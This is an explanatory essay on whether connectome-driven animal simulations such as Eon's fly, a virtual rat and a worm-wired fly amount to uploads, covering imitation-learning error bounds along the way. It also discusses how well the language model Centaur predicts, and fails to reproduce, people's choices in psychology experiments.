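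The other results fit this explanation. With the mushroom body, which supplies the valence, disabled, the flies did little better than a random walk. When Minnick and colleagues weakened some of the mushroom body's output connections while the fly was exploring, it began to turn away from the odour, which corresponds to V becoming negative in the simplified rule. The network may well represent something real about whether a fly should like a smell, but that is a much smaller ability than finding a way round walls to reach it.

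A comparison with shuffled wiring can mislead if the interface produces most of the behaviour. The real network can beat every shuffled one because it supplies the one number that a hand-written rule needs.

### Can an upload be partial?

When The Verge put the experts' criticisms to Andregg, he stood by his claim but qualified it. He said the simulation "isn't a perfect replica of a fly" and that Eon had never said it was. He described uploading as having different levels rather than being "a binary concept". Earlier he had compared the fly to a minimum viable product, a basic first version that a start-up intends to improve.

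Shiu was more willing to stop calling it an upload. He told The Transmitter that the simulation was not a full copy of a fly, and that perhaps Eon should call it "a digital twin or an embodied model". He added that the company had partly wanted to show people that this work was exciting and no longer science fiction.

Eon itself describes the system even more modestly, as covering a small subset of the senses and a handful of behaviours, with a control interface much simpler than a fly's. It also warns against taking the results as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. Eon calls the system a platform for research and demonstration, a description that would have caused little argument if the company had used it in the announcement.

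Andregg is right that copies can be more or less faithful. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation allows for different levels of detail, and no one knows which level a fly requires. But if a simulation counts as a partial upload because it contains some of an animal's wiring, then the Shiu model was already one in 2024, before it had a body. So were the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues and every other model that uses anatomical data, including worm models that do little but crawl. "Partial upload" would then mean only "model based on anatomy", while still suggesting to the public that an animal had been copied into a computer.

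A scale of partial uploads would make sense if it measured progress towards copying a particular animal. Eon's fly would score badly on that scale. The Verge notes that the simulation combines data from several animals. Its connection strengths come from synapse counts rather than measurements of one fly's synapses, so anything that fly had learned is probably missing. Andregg said in his announcement that the simulated fly can't form long-term memories, and Bates added that it does not fly.

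"Digital twin" is also too strong a term if it means a model of one particular individual. Nobody has shown that the simulation behaves more like the fly whose brain was scanned than like any other fly. Shiu's other suggestion, "embodied model", describes the simulation accurately.

Wissner-Gross's claim to be first also needs qualifying. He wrote in *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* that no earlier whole-brain emulation had run the full cycle from sensing to movement. But the model modWorm had already linked most of a worm's neurons to a body that sent signals back to them, and its movement came from simulated neurons and muscles instead of pre-trained controllers. Eon's brain model is several hundred times larger, but it controls its body much less directly.

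### Fly brains that played video games

The same questions came up again in September 2026, this time mostly as a joke. On 3 September, Janelia and Google released the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons. Within days, people were posting videos of it playing video games.

On 5 September, Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science graduate student at Georgia Tech, put the simulated fly into the building game Minecraft, where it could fly, groom itself and look for food. Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), a Chinese article on the craze, explains that events in the game became inputs to the network, and that the network's activity influenced which action the fly took. According to Huxiu, these experiments combined the connectome with rules that people had designed, and did not copy a mind.

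Gizmodo (2026) describes several others. The software engineer Alex Wormuth set out to train a fly brain on the shooting game Doom. Each frame stimulated sensory neurons, the network's activity controlled the player, and taking damage activated two dopamine neurons as a training signal. Jessica Paquette connected the network to Super Mario 64, using code written entirely by the AI model GPT Astra. In her video, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. Someone else tuned a simulated fly to pose as the letters Y, M, C and A in response to four musical tones.

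The fly that played Beat Saber looked the most skilful, but it failed on every track except the one it had trained on. Mineault explains that it failed because it made little use of what it saw. The blocks in a given track always arrive in the same order and at the same times, so a player that has learned the sequence of movements can do well without looking. Changing the track is an undemanding way to test for this, since the game, the controls and the task stay the same.

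Mineault looked for the source code behind these videos and found that most of the projects he could trace did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Some trained a very flexible controller on the output of the connectome. Others trained the connectome itself by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting an artificial neural network's connections to reduce its errors. In both cases, he writes, the connectome is "beside the point", because the training would probably have worked with some other network. He welcomed the projects as a way to interest the public in real data, and expected that some might lead to proper research.

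Games also make it harder to choose the links fairly. Eon could connect MN9 to the proboscis because that is what MN9 controls in a fly. No neuron in a fly corresponds to the button that fires a gun in Doom, so the programmer has to choose a neuron or let software find one. Nobody can check the result against the animal either, because there are no observations of living flies playing the game.

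## Networks trained to imitate movement: a virtual rat and a fly body run by worm wiring

The controllers that moved the legs of Eon's virtual fly had learned to walk by copying recordings of real flies. This method, called imitation learning, is now a common way to make a simulated animal move convincingly. The training rewards a match with recorded movement, so a good match afterwards mostly shows that the training worked. To learn about the animal itself, researchers have to check something the training did not reward.

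### What the network receives and what earns a reward

*MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that trains such networks for a rat, a fly, a worm, a stick insect and the forelimb of a mouse. The software takes points on the animal's body that other programs have tracked in video and finds the joint angles of a simulated body that best fit them. These angles give the simulated body a sequence of poses to follow.

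At each moment the network receives the next five time steps of the target movement, expressed as differences from the simulated body's current position. It also receives the state of the body, including its joint angles, how fast they are changing, and which way is up. An encoder compresses the target into a short list of numbers, which Zhang and colleagues call the "motor intention". A decoder combines this with the signals from the body and produces a command for each actuator (the rat has 38). The physics engine then calculates how the body moves, and the cycle repeats.

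Nobody can simply give the network the right commands to copy, because a camera records movement but not the forces behind it. The network therefore learns by reinforcement learning, trying commands and receiving a higher reward the closer the body stays to its target. For the rat, the reward adds up four scores, for the body's position, its direction, its joint angles, and the positions of its paws and head. Each score has the form

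r = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance from the target and σ sets how strict the score is. A perfect match scores 1, an error of σ scores 0.61, and an error of 2σ scores 0.14.

On clips that Zhang and colleagues had held out of training, points on the virtual rat's body were typically within about 10 millimetres of their targets, which is less than 5% of a rat's length. Training on about 100 five-second clips was enough for the network to do nearly as well on new clips as on familiar ones.

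The reward does not include food, fear or any other reason a rat has for moving. The network learns how to rear up, and the recording determines when it does so.

### How small errors grow

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, uses no reward. The learner sees what an expert saw at each step and learns to predict what the expert did. This is one-step prediction, and problems arise when the learner has to act on its own.

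Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. It steers almost perfectly there, but sooner or later a small error takes it towards the verge. It has no examples to copy there, so its next error is likely to be larger. The same problem arises when Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices, has to continue from its own earlier choices instead of a person's.

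Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let J be the total expected cost of a run of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's average error rate in the situations the expert meets. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The learner makes Tε errors on average over one of the expert's runs. Each error can spoil at most T steps, so the extra cost is at most Tε × T.

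With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, this gives

100² × 0.01 = 100

The total cost of a 100-step run can't exceed 100, so the bound allows complete failure. Over 10 steps, it allows an extra cost of only 1. A learner can fail completely over 100 steps if it always gets the first step wrong and never recovers, even if it would get the other 99 right when put back on the expert's path. Its error rate on the expert's recordings is 1%, but it fails at every step when it runs on its own.

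Errors usually spread more evenly than that. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula from an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006:

expected mistakes = T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

This formula applies if each error makes all later outputs wrong until another error happens to correct them. With a 1% chance of error per step, it gives about 29 wrong outputs in 100 steps. The same learner would produce one wrong output, on average, if it received the correct previous output at every step.

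### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a learner on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and note the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again on all of it, and return to step 2.

The driver now has to show how to steer back from the verge, because the learner has been there. If the learner ends up with an error rate of ε in its own situations, the bound becomes

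J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always put things right within five steps, u is at most 5, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 5 to the cost instead of 100. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods on both.

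Step 3 is impossible with a rat, because nobody can ask it what it would do in a posture that only a clumsy simulation gets into, and the recordings don't contain the answer. Experimenters could push the animal off balance and film its recovery, but this would cover only the pushes they thought to try.

The software by Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem by having the network practise controlling the simulated body. During training, the network's output moves the body and the network receives a reward in whatever posture results, so it learns to correct its own small errors. It gets little practice with large ones, because the software ends a run when the body falls or strays too far from the target. It also learns only how to get back to the recorded movement, whereas a real rat that stumbled might stop, sniff or run away.

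Practice did not remove all the errors. Zhang and colleagues tested the virtual rat on a long recording not used in training. About 75% of runs were still following the target after half a minute, and about 40% after two minutes. They report that errors slowly built up when the network failed to recover fully from a mistake, even though it always received the next five steps of the real rat's movement.

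### When the growth does not occur

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can do much better than the T² bound suggests. They measure error over whole runs instead of single steps.

Let ρ be the probability that a learner acting alone departs from the expert at least once during a run. Until the first departure, both are in the same situations. If the expert always acts in the same way in a given situation, ρ is therefore also the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert somewhere along one of the expert's own runs. This means that we can estimate ρ from recordings of the expert, without letting the learner loose. A departure can cost at most the whole run, so

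J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + Tρ

If 5% of 100-step runs contain a departure, the extra cost is at most 5.

The remaining problem is to make ρ small. Foster and colleagues do this with a particular training penalty, the logarithmic loss. If the learner gave probability p to what the expert actually did, the penalty is log(1/p). Adding up the penalties over a run gives the penalty for the probability of the whole run, so the training fits complete runs. They proved that ρ then shrinks in proportion to the number of recorded runs, however long the runs are, under these conditions:

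- the expert is deterministic;
- the set of rules the learner can choose from includes the expert's own rule;
- the learner uses the same rule at every step, or at least shares its adjustable numbers between steps, so that a longer task does not mean more to learn.

The older bound remains true, and a 1% error rate can still lead to complete failure. Foster and colleagues changed the estimate of how much data a learner needs to avoid that failure. They also trained imitators of a simulated walker and an Atari game player, and performance did not get worse as the task got longer. The result for text generation was roughly the same, but less clear.

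Animals don't meet the first condition. Foster and colleagues proved that for experts that act partly at random, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the run's length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The second condition is also doubtful for any model that lacks something the animal uses. If flies walk differently when hungry and the model has no information about hunger, it can't represent the fly's rule.

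Movement is also hard to imitate because a learner can almost never match an expert's joint forces exactly, as it could match a choice from a short list of actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a body where small disturbances die away by themselves. In their proof, the learner may be controlling either of two bodies, each with its own expert, and has too few recordings to work out which. Any rule that copies the expert closely makes one of the two bodies unstable.

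Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent this result, and more complicated imitators can too, such as those that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking). *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies another approach, rounding actions to a discrete set and controlling the rounding error.

Evidence is mixed on how much the worst case matters in practice. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that Foster and colleagues' assumptions do not suit continuous control, yet their simulated walker has continuous actions and its errors did not grow. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports less encouraging results from tracking errors in a trained system. Where the rate of growth or decay was clear, many states amplified the error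 and few were clearly stable. The paper recommends training recovery explicitly by disturbing the system, rather than relying on ordinary imitation to produce it.

### A virtual rat compared with rat brains

Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard built the virtual rat with Google DeepMind, using an earlier version of the system that Zhang and colleagues later extended to other species. They trained it on recordings of freely moving rats, which included walking, rearing and grooming. *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across natural behavior* (Aldarondo, 2022) reports that the trained model reproduced this variety of behaviour and also worked on examples it had not seen.

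The network's task was to turn a desired movement into the forces that produce it. Engineers call a model that does this an inverse dynamics model. Harvard Gazette's *Want to make robots more agile?* (2024) gives the example of reaching for a cup of coffee, in which the brain works out the path the arm should follow and then the commands to the muscles. Many neuroscientists think the brain contains such models, but a rat's movements alone cannot show whether it does.

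Ölveczky's team therefore compared activity inside the network with recordings from the motor cortex and striatum of rats making the same movements. The network's activity predicted the neural activity accurately, and did so better than "representational" models, which describe what a neuron does in terms of features of the movement itself, such as the angle of a joint. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) reviews work of this kind.

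The match between the network's internal activity and a rat's is evidence of more than good movement, because the training rewarded the network only for where the body went. The fly vision network by Lappalainen and colleagues passed a similar test after learning only to detect motion. The rat network predicted the activity of neurons in the motor cortex better than a list of joint angles did. If those neurons simply tracked posture, the joint angles should have done at least as well. The result suggests that these brain areas do something similar to the network, which finds the forces needed to move the body.

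It is weaker evidence about how they do it. The network's units do not correspond to particular neurons, so a silencing test is not possible. Zhang and colleagues call their version of the method "neuromechanical emulation", but the controller is a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

The virtual rat also leaves out most of what decides a rat's behaviour, because at every moment it follows a recording of a real rat. Tests on held-out clips show only that it can follow new recordings of a familiar kind. Without a recording to follow, it would do nothing sensible. Harvard Gazette describes giving the virtual animal autonomy to solve tasks as a possible next step.

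Zhang and colleagues took a small step in this direction by replacing the encoder that reads the target movement with a newly trained network. They still set the goal themselves, by rewarding the network for getting out of a bowl of uneven ground while staying upright. When they kept the decoder fixed, the rat left the bowl with a fairly natural gait. When they let the decoder change as well, the rat earned the same reward with jittery, unnatural movements. A network that started without any imitation training failed. So the decoder had learned something reusable about how rats move, and the reward alone did not favour natural movement over unnatural.

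### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

A trained network can also produce realistic movement when most of the biology inside it is wrong. Bing Brunton, Elliott Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx*, their reply to Eon. Their simulation works as follows:

1. In the simulated fly, 148 sensors measure the angles of the legs and body and how quickly they are changing.
2. These signals go to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random mixtures. A neuron that detects smells in a worm may receive the angle of a fly's knee.
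3. The signals spread through a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons. The strength of each connection comes from the number of synapses, and its sign from the neurotransmitter.
4. A motor decoder turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

Brunton and colleagues trained only the decoder, using the software by Zhang and colleagues, to imitate the joint movements of real walking flies. They kept the random links and the worm's synapses fixed. The simulated fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination.

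Brunton and colleagues call the model "biologically meaningless". Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body. They also argue that the model is not an emulation, because its parts no longer play the roles they had in the animal. One can record from a simulated worm neuron while the fly walks, but the recording gives no evidence about what that neuron does in a worm, or about any neuron in a fly.

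Brunton and colleagues explain the fly's walking by comparing the worm's wiring to the fixed network in reservoir computing. There, a network with fixed and often random connections turns a few inputs into many different signals, and training adjusts only how those signals are combined into an output. The stepping legs send a repeating signal into the worm network, whose neurons repeat it with different shapes and delays. The decoder learns which combination to use for each joint. Since all the learning takes place in the decoder, Brunton and colleagues write, a randomly connected network would do equally well.

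The fault lies in how the two animals' models are connected, not in either model alone. In their view, even an accurate brain and an accurate body make a meaningless whole if they are connected unrealistically. They think realistic virtual animals are possible if modellers connect the right neurons to the right muscles and sensors and test the predictions in living animals.

### What the reviewers objected to

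The journal eLife published the paper on 17 August 2026 with three reviews, and no revised version had appeared by early December. The journal's editors judged the evidence for the main claim solid but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods.

The most serious objection is that Brunton and colleagues did not test their explanation. As one reviewer of *The digital sphinx* pointed out, they could have replaced the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled version of the same connections, or some other simple system. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that the experiment points other researchers to this control. He expects even 300 neurons to provide enough variety for a trained network to make a fly's legs move reasonably.

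Without the control, we can't rule out that the worm's wiring contributes to the result. Two reviewers suggested that the decoder might be using a rhythm the worm's circuit is suited to produce, since a crawling worm bends rhythmically and a walking fly steps rhythmically. The result would then have some meaning, though the network would still be a poor model of a fly. Brunton and colleagues' account of the neural activity counts somewhat against this suggestion, since they attribute the activity's rhythm to signals from the stepping legs.

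The choice of walking may also have made the task easy. Suppose two neurons follow the same rhythm a quarter of a cycle apart. A decoder that adds them in the right proportions,

a sin(ωt) + b cos(ωt)

can produce a wave of any height and timing at that rhythm. The worm has about 140 motor neurons, which offer far more to combine, and steady walking repeats the same movements over and over. One reviewer expected the worm's wiring to do worse at navigating by sight. Another noted that nobody had measured how complex the walking task was, so its difficulty remains unknown.

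The hardest objection concerns models that are not deliberately absurd. We know the sphinx is a bad model because it was built with a worm's wiring in a fly's body. If it had used a fly's brain with plausible sensory connections, but had been wrong in some less obvious way, it is unclear whether the results would have revealed the error.

### Fly wiring against random and shuffled networks

A study from Tsinghua University ran the kind of control that the sphinx lacked, with a fly's wiring. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, built a controller whose connections follow the connectome of a fly's brain. They trained it first to copy an existing artificial controller and then by reinforcement learning. They gave the same training to three other networks:

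- a rewired network, in which each neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections but gets new partners;
- a random network with the same total numbers of neurons and connections;
- an ordinary artificial network with no resemblance to a brain.

The rewired network is the most demanding comparison because it differs from the real wiring only in which neurons connect to which. If it performed just as well, the real wiring's specific connections would not matter. The random network is easier to beat because it also lacks the highly connected neurons of a real brain.

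The table gives the average error in the simulated fly's orientation, in degrees:

| Task | Real wiring | Rewired | Random | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, straight | 4.96 | 7.84 | 12.11 | 6.76 |
| Faster, straight | 5.57 | 7.77 | 11.33 | 7.18 |
| Faster, turning | 6.36 | 9.72 | 17.45 | 8.85 |
| Faster, turning sharply | 8.29 | 13.55 | 125.36 | 13.90 |

The real wiring did best on every task. But on a straight path, even the random network was off by only about 12 degrees, and it failed badly only on the sharpest turns. This supports the suspicion that steady walking is easy to imitate. A demonstration of straight walking alone would have made these networks look much more alike than they are.

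The comparison was unfair in one way, because the real wiring had connection strengths based on synapse counts, while all the connections in the rewired and random networks had the same strength. When Jin and colleagues removed these strengths from the real wiring, it still did better than the other networks. They conclude that the specific wiring of the fly's brain makes the control stable.

The wiring clearly helped the network learn, but it is much less clear that the wiring served its natural function. The software compresses everything the fly senses into 32 numbers and sends the same 32 to every sensory neuron, so neurons for smell receive information about the legs, as they do in the sphinx. The connectome does not include the nerve cord, so a trained decoder turns the brain's output directly into joint movements. Jin and colleagues also treat glutamate as excitatory, an assumption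 that made Shiu and colleagues' feeding model less accurate.

By Brunton and colleagues' standard, this model too has an unrealistic connection between brain and body, yet it passes the test against shuffled wiring. It may pass because the real wiring carries any information from input to output more efficiently than shuffled wiring does. So, as with Minnick and colleagues' odour-seeking fly, beating a shuffled network does not rule out a bad model. A better check would be to activate a steering neuron such as DNa02 in the trained network and see whether the simulated fly turns as a living one does.

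## Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices

Researchers have also trained models to imitate how people make decisions. These models train on transcripts of psychology experiments and learn to predict what each participant chose. The best-known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They described it as able to predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that someone can put into words.

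Centaur predicts people's next choices better than almost all the specialised psychological models that Binz and colleagues compared it with. Critics doubt that it behaves like a person when it makes the choices itself, and some suspect that its output depends little on the task.

### How Binz and colleagues built Centaur

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The team wrote each experiment out as text, with one transcript for each participant's whole session. The transcript of a gambling task, for example, gives the instructions and then a line for each round, with the participant's choice and the points it earned.

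The training left Llama's own numbers alone and adjusted a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original model. If X is the input to one of Llama's layers and W holds the layer's original weights, the new output is

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ and L₂ are narrow tables of numbers, which keeps the addition small, and α scales it. The training penalised Centaur only for errors in predicting participants' responses, not the rest of the text.

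### Results on new participants and new experiments

Before each choice, Centaur gives every option a probability. Binz and colleagues scored it by the negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithmic loss, log(1/p), averaged over the participants' real choices, where p is the probability Centaur gave to the option the participant chose. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always gave two options equal chances would score log 2, or about 0.69.

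Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table compares it with Llama before the extra training and with psychologists' own models of each task:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
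| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat those models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The comparison favoured Centaur somewhat, because each cognitive model used the same settings for every participant, whereas psychologists normally fit such a model to one person at a time.

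The new cover story replaced the spaceships in the "two-step task" with magic carpets. In the familiar version, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. On the planet, the participant picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. If a ship makes its less usual trip and the participant finds treasure, someone who just repeats whatever led to treasure will take the same ship again, while someone who thinks about the routes will switch ships, because the other one usually goes to that planet. The choices and probabilities worked the same way with the carpets, so the new version doesn't put the model in a novel situation.

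Adding a third option is a slightly bigger change. Psych-101 includes gambling tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10, but its settings came from a two-option task.

Logical reasoning is the best test of the three because Binz and colleagues kept all such experiments out of the training data. Centaur did better than Llama on these, and also did well on six other kinds of experiment missing from Psych-101, including moral decisions and economic games. Its score on logic can't be compared with the others because scores depend on the number of possible answers.

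Centaur's makers have since tested it on more tasks it had not trained on. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) draws these tasks from Psych-201, a dataset three and a half times as large as the one used to train Centaur. Centaur's extra training on people's choices improved its predictions on the new tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, a modest but fairly clear gain. The training that turns language models into assistants made them worse at predicting people. Giving a model a participant's age, nationality and similar details barely changed how well it predicted that person, which suggests that such details would be of little help in copying a particular individual.

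All these tests use one-step prediction. At every trial, Centaur sees what the participant really did on all the earlier ones.

### Why a good forecaster can be a bad participant

The Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack said Centaur could do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject" (*Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, New York Times). However, predicting a human subject is easier than behaving like one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a reversal task.

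A participant chooses between two options, A and B, 100 times. A gives a reward 80% of the time and B 20%. After trial 50 these probabilities swap without warning, so the participant has to notice that B is now the better option and switch to it.

Suppose a participant chooses A for the first 55 trials and B for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts the participant will repeat their previous choice gets 98 of 99 predictions right, starting from the second trial. Its only error is at the switch from A to B, which is what the experiment was designed to study.

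If the same model has to play the game itself, it picks an option and stays with it for all 100 trials. It can expect 50 rewards whichever option it starts with, while the participant can expect 77:

participant: (50 × 0.8) + (5 × 0.2) + (45 × 0.8) = 77
model: (50 × 0.8) + (50 × 0.2) = 50

The model could also repeat its last choice with a probability of 98/99 instead of always. Its negative log-likelihood on this participant would then be about 0.06, far below the 0.69 of a coin toss. If it ran on its own, it would switch occasionally, but the timing would be unrelated to the rewards.

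The repetition rule predicts so well because the participant adapts and the model copies the result. Once the participant has switched to B, the transcript shows B, and the model repeats it. In free-running generation, the transcript contains only the model's own choices and the rewards they brought, so nothing corrects a model that ignores rewards. The repetition rule would fail even if it never made an error, unlike a learner that fails because small errors build up.

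### Centaur playing the games itself

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur both ways on three tasks. For free-running generation, they gave it the instructions, let it choose, added its choice and the resulting reward to the transcript, and repeated this until the task ended.

The first task was the reversal task. The choices to be predicted came from a simple learning model rather than from people. This model keeps an estimate V of what each option is worth and updates the one it has just chosen:

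V ← V + 0.5 × (r − V)

The reward r is 1 or 0. The chance of choosing A then depends on the gap between the two estimates:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.5 × (V_A − V_B)))

If V_A is 0.8 and V_B is 0.2, the model chooses A 82% of the time. One unrewarded choice of A halves V_A to 0.4 and lowers the probability of choosing A to 62%. A second unrewarded choice makes the two estimates equal, so the model is as likely to choose B as A. A few unrewarded choices after the swap are therefore enough to change its behaviour.

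Centaur predicted this model's choices better than Llama did. When Centaur played alone, though, it shifted only weakly from A to B after the swap. In some runs it settled on one option early and never left it, as the repetition rule would. In others it switched between the two as if choosing at random. Llama adapted more like the learning model.

The data were synthetic, so Centaur's failure to match them exactly does not by itself show that it fails to match people. But people switch within several trials of a reversal, so the runs that never switched were not human-like. The result for Llama is harder to interpret. Namazova and colleagues used a version trained to follow instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Centaur's own training.

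The second task, the horizon task, tests how people choose between exploring and using what they already know. After four instructed choices, a participant gets either one free choice or six. People with six are more willing to begin with the option they know less about, because they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur had trained on this task and predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model. When it made the choices on its own, it behaved no differently with six choices than with one and, unlike people, did not move towards the better option over time.

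Binz and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about the same task. In their free-running simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8, and both explored to a similar degree. The results on earnings are compatible, because a player can earn as many points as people do without making its choices in the order they would. The results on exploration are harder to reconcile, but the two teams measured different things. Binz and colleagues estimated how much extra value each player put on information, while Namazova and colleagues counted how often each player picked the better option at each point in the game.

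Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur freely on the two-step task. Different runs showed the same range of strategies as different people, from repeating rewarded choices to working out where each first choice was likely to lead. Centaur can therefore behave like people when run freely, but whether it does seems to depend on the task and on which feature of the behaviour one checks.

Namazova and colleagues' third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. It was the most demanding of the three for Centaur, because Centaur had to act on its own in an experiment that was not part of its extra training. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out which rule applies from being told "right" or "wrong". The rule changes without notice. People sometimes stick with the old rule for too long, or lose track of a rule they had already found. Centaur made both errors far more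 often than people did, and a model designed for this test beat it at both prediction and playing.

### Removing or contradicting the instructions

A model can also predict well through shortcut learning, in which it learns an easy regularity in its training data that gives the right answer without the skill the task was meant to require. People in these experiments often repeat a choice or alternate between options, so their past choices might be enough to guess the next one.

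In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the history of choices was removed. Xie and Zhu concluded that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the order of people's choices.

Those prompts still contained scraps from which Centaur might have worked out the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore went further on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. In one of these, participants learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens. They see how leafy and branchy a tree is, press one key to plant it or another to reject it, and then find out what it was worth. Liu and Ding changed the prompts in three ways:

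- They removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
- They removed everything except the participant's key presses.
- They kept the record but replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J whenever a certain marker appeared, whatever came before or after it. The marker comes before every choice in the transcripts, so a model that obeyed would always choose J.

Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or was told to output J. In each of these two conditions, it beat Llama on two of the four tasks. When given only the key presses, it beat the cognitive models on two tasks.

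However, Centaur performed best with the original prompts on every task, and the differences were statistically significant. So it did use the information that Liu and Ding removed. They acknowledge this, but suggest that the original prompts may have helped partly because they resembled the training data. They conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions, though they say this doesn't rule out the general approach.

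The order to output J is weaker evidence than it first appears. A person given that order would presumably press J every time, but Centaur was trained to predict participants' choices, not to obey instructions. Its prompt also contained the earlier choices of a participant who had never seen the order and often pressed other keys. Anyone predicting the choices of a person who had ignored an order for fifty trials would stop expecting them to follow it. A fairer test would give Centaur the same order but let it generate all the choices itself, so that the transcript included none from a participant who hadn't seen the order.

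The result with only key presses is a bigger problem for Centaur's supporters. If Centaur can beat a cognitive model using only a list of letters, then beating that model is poor evidence that Centaur has captured how people do the task. This weakens the main comparison, at least for those two tasks, whether or not Centaur normally relies on the shortcut.

### Which parts of the prompt smaller models use

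In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested the shortcut explanation on many more experiments. They trained fourteen smaller models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Centaur's training data rather than using Centaur itself. Using eight of these models, they removed information from the prompts step by step in 27 experiments.

They measured how much of a model's predictive success survived each step. With k options to choose from, guessing scores log k, so they calculated

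R = (log k − score with the altered prompt) / (log k − score with the full prompt)

R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing. For example, if a model scores 0.44 on a two-option task with the full prompt and 0.48 without the instructions, R is (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44), or about 0.84.

| Prompt | Average R |
|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
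| Details of what participants saw and earned also hidden | −0.12 |
| Only a minimal list of options and the past choices left | −0.26 |

In the third condition, each trial kept its usual wording, but phrases such as "some points" or "a shape" replaced the details. The models lost most of their success, so they must have relied heavily on what participants had seen and earned, which a shortcut based only on past choices would ignore. Oh and Gobet also reproduced Liu and Ding's finding that removing the instructions does little harm to the models' predictions. In most of these experiments, the record of the trials probably makes the task clear enough without the instructions.

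The odd wording may have caused part of the drop. A model that merely lacked information could give every option an equal chance and score no worse than guessing. These models scored worse, so the wording must have misled them as well, and the figures probably overstate how much they depended on the missing details.

A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only the order of the trials. In one task, participants see three objects and pick the odd one out. The sets are unrelated, so the order of earlier sets should not matter. In another task, participants choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and each offer depends on their previous answer. Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. The models' predictions hardly changed in the first task but did change in the second, as they should. A model that had learned only to continue sequences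 of key presses would be unlikely to show this difference.

Results from the smaller models also show how much Centaur's success depends on familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion adjustable numbers predicted new participants in the Psych-101 experiments as well as Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur, which is over a hundred times larger. The eight main models scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on these experiments. On 18 new experiments from Psych-201, they scored between 0.79 and 1.03, and the larger models did clearly better.

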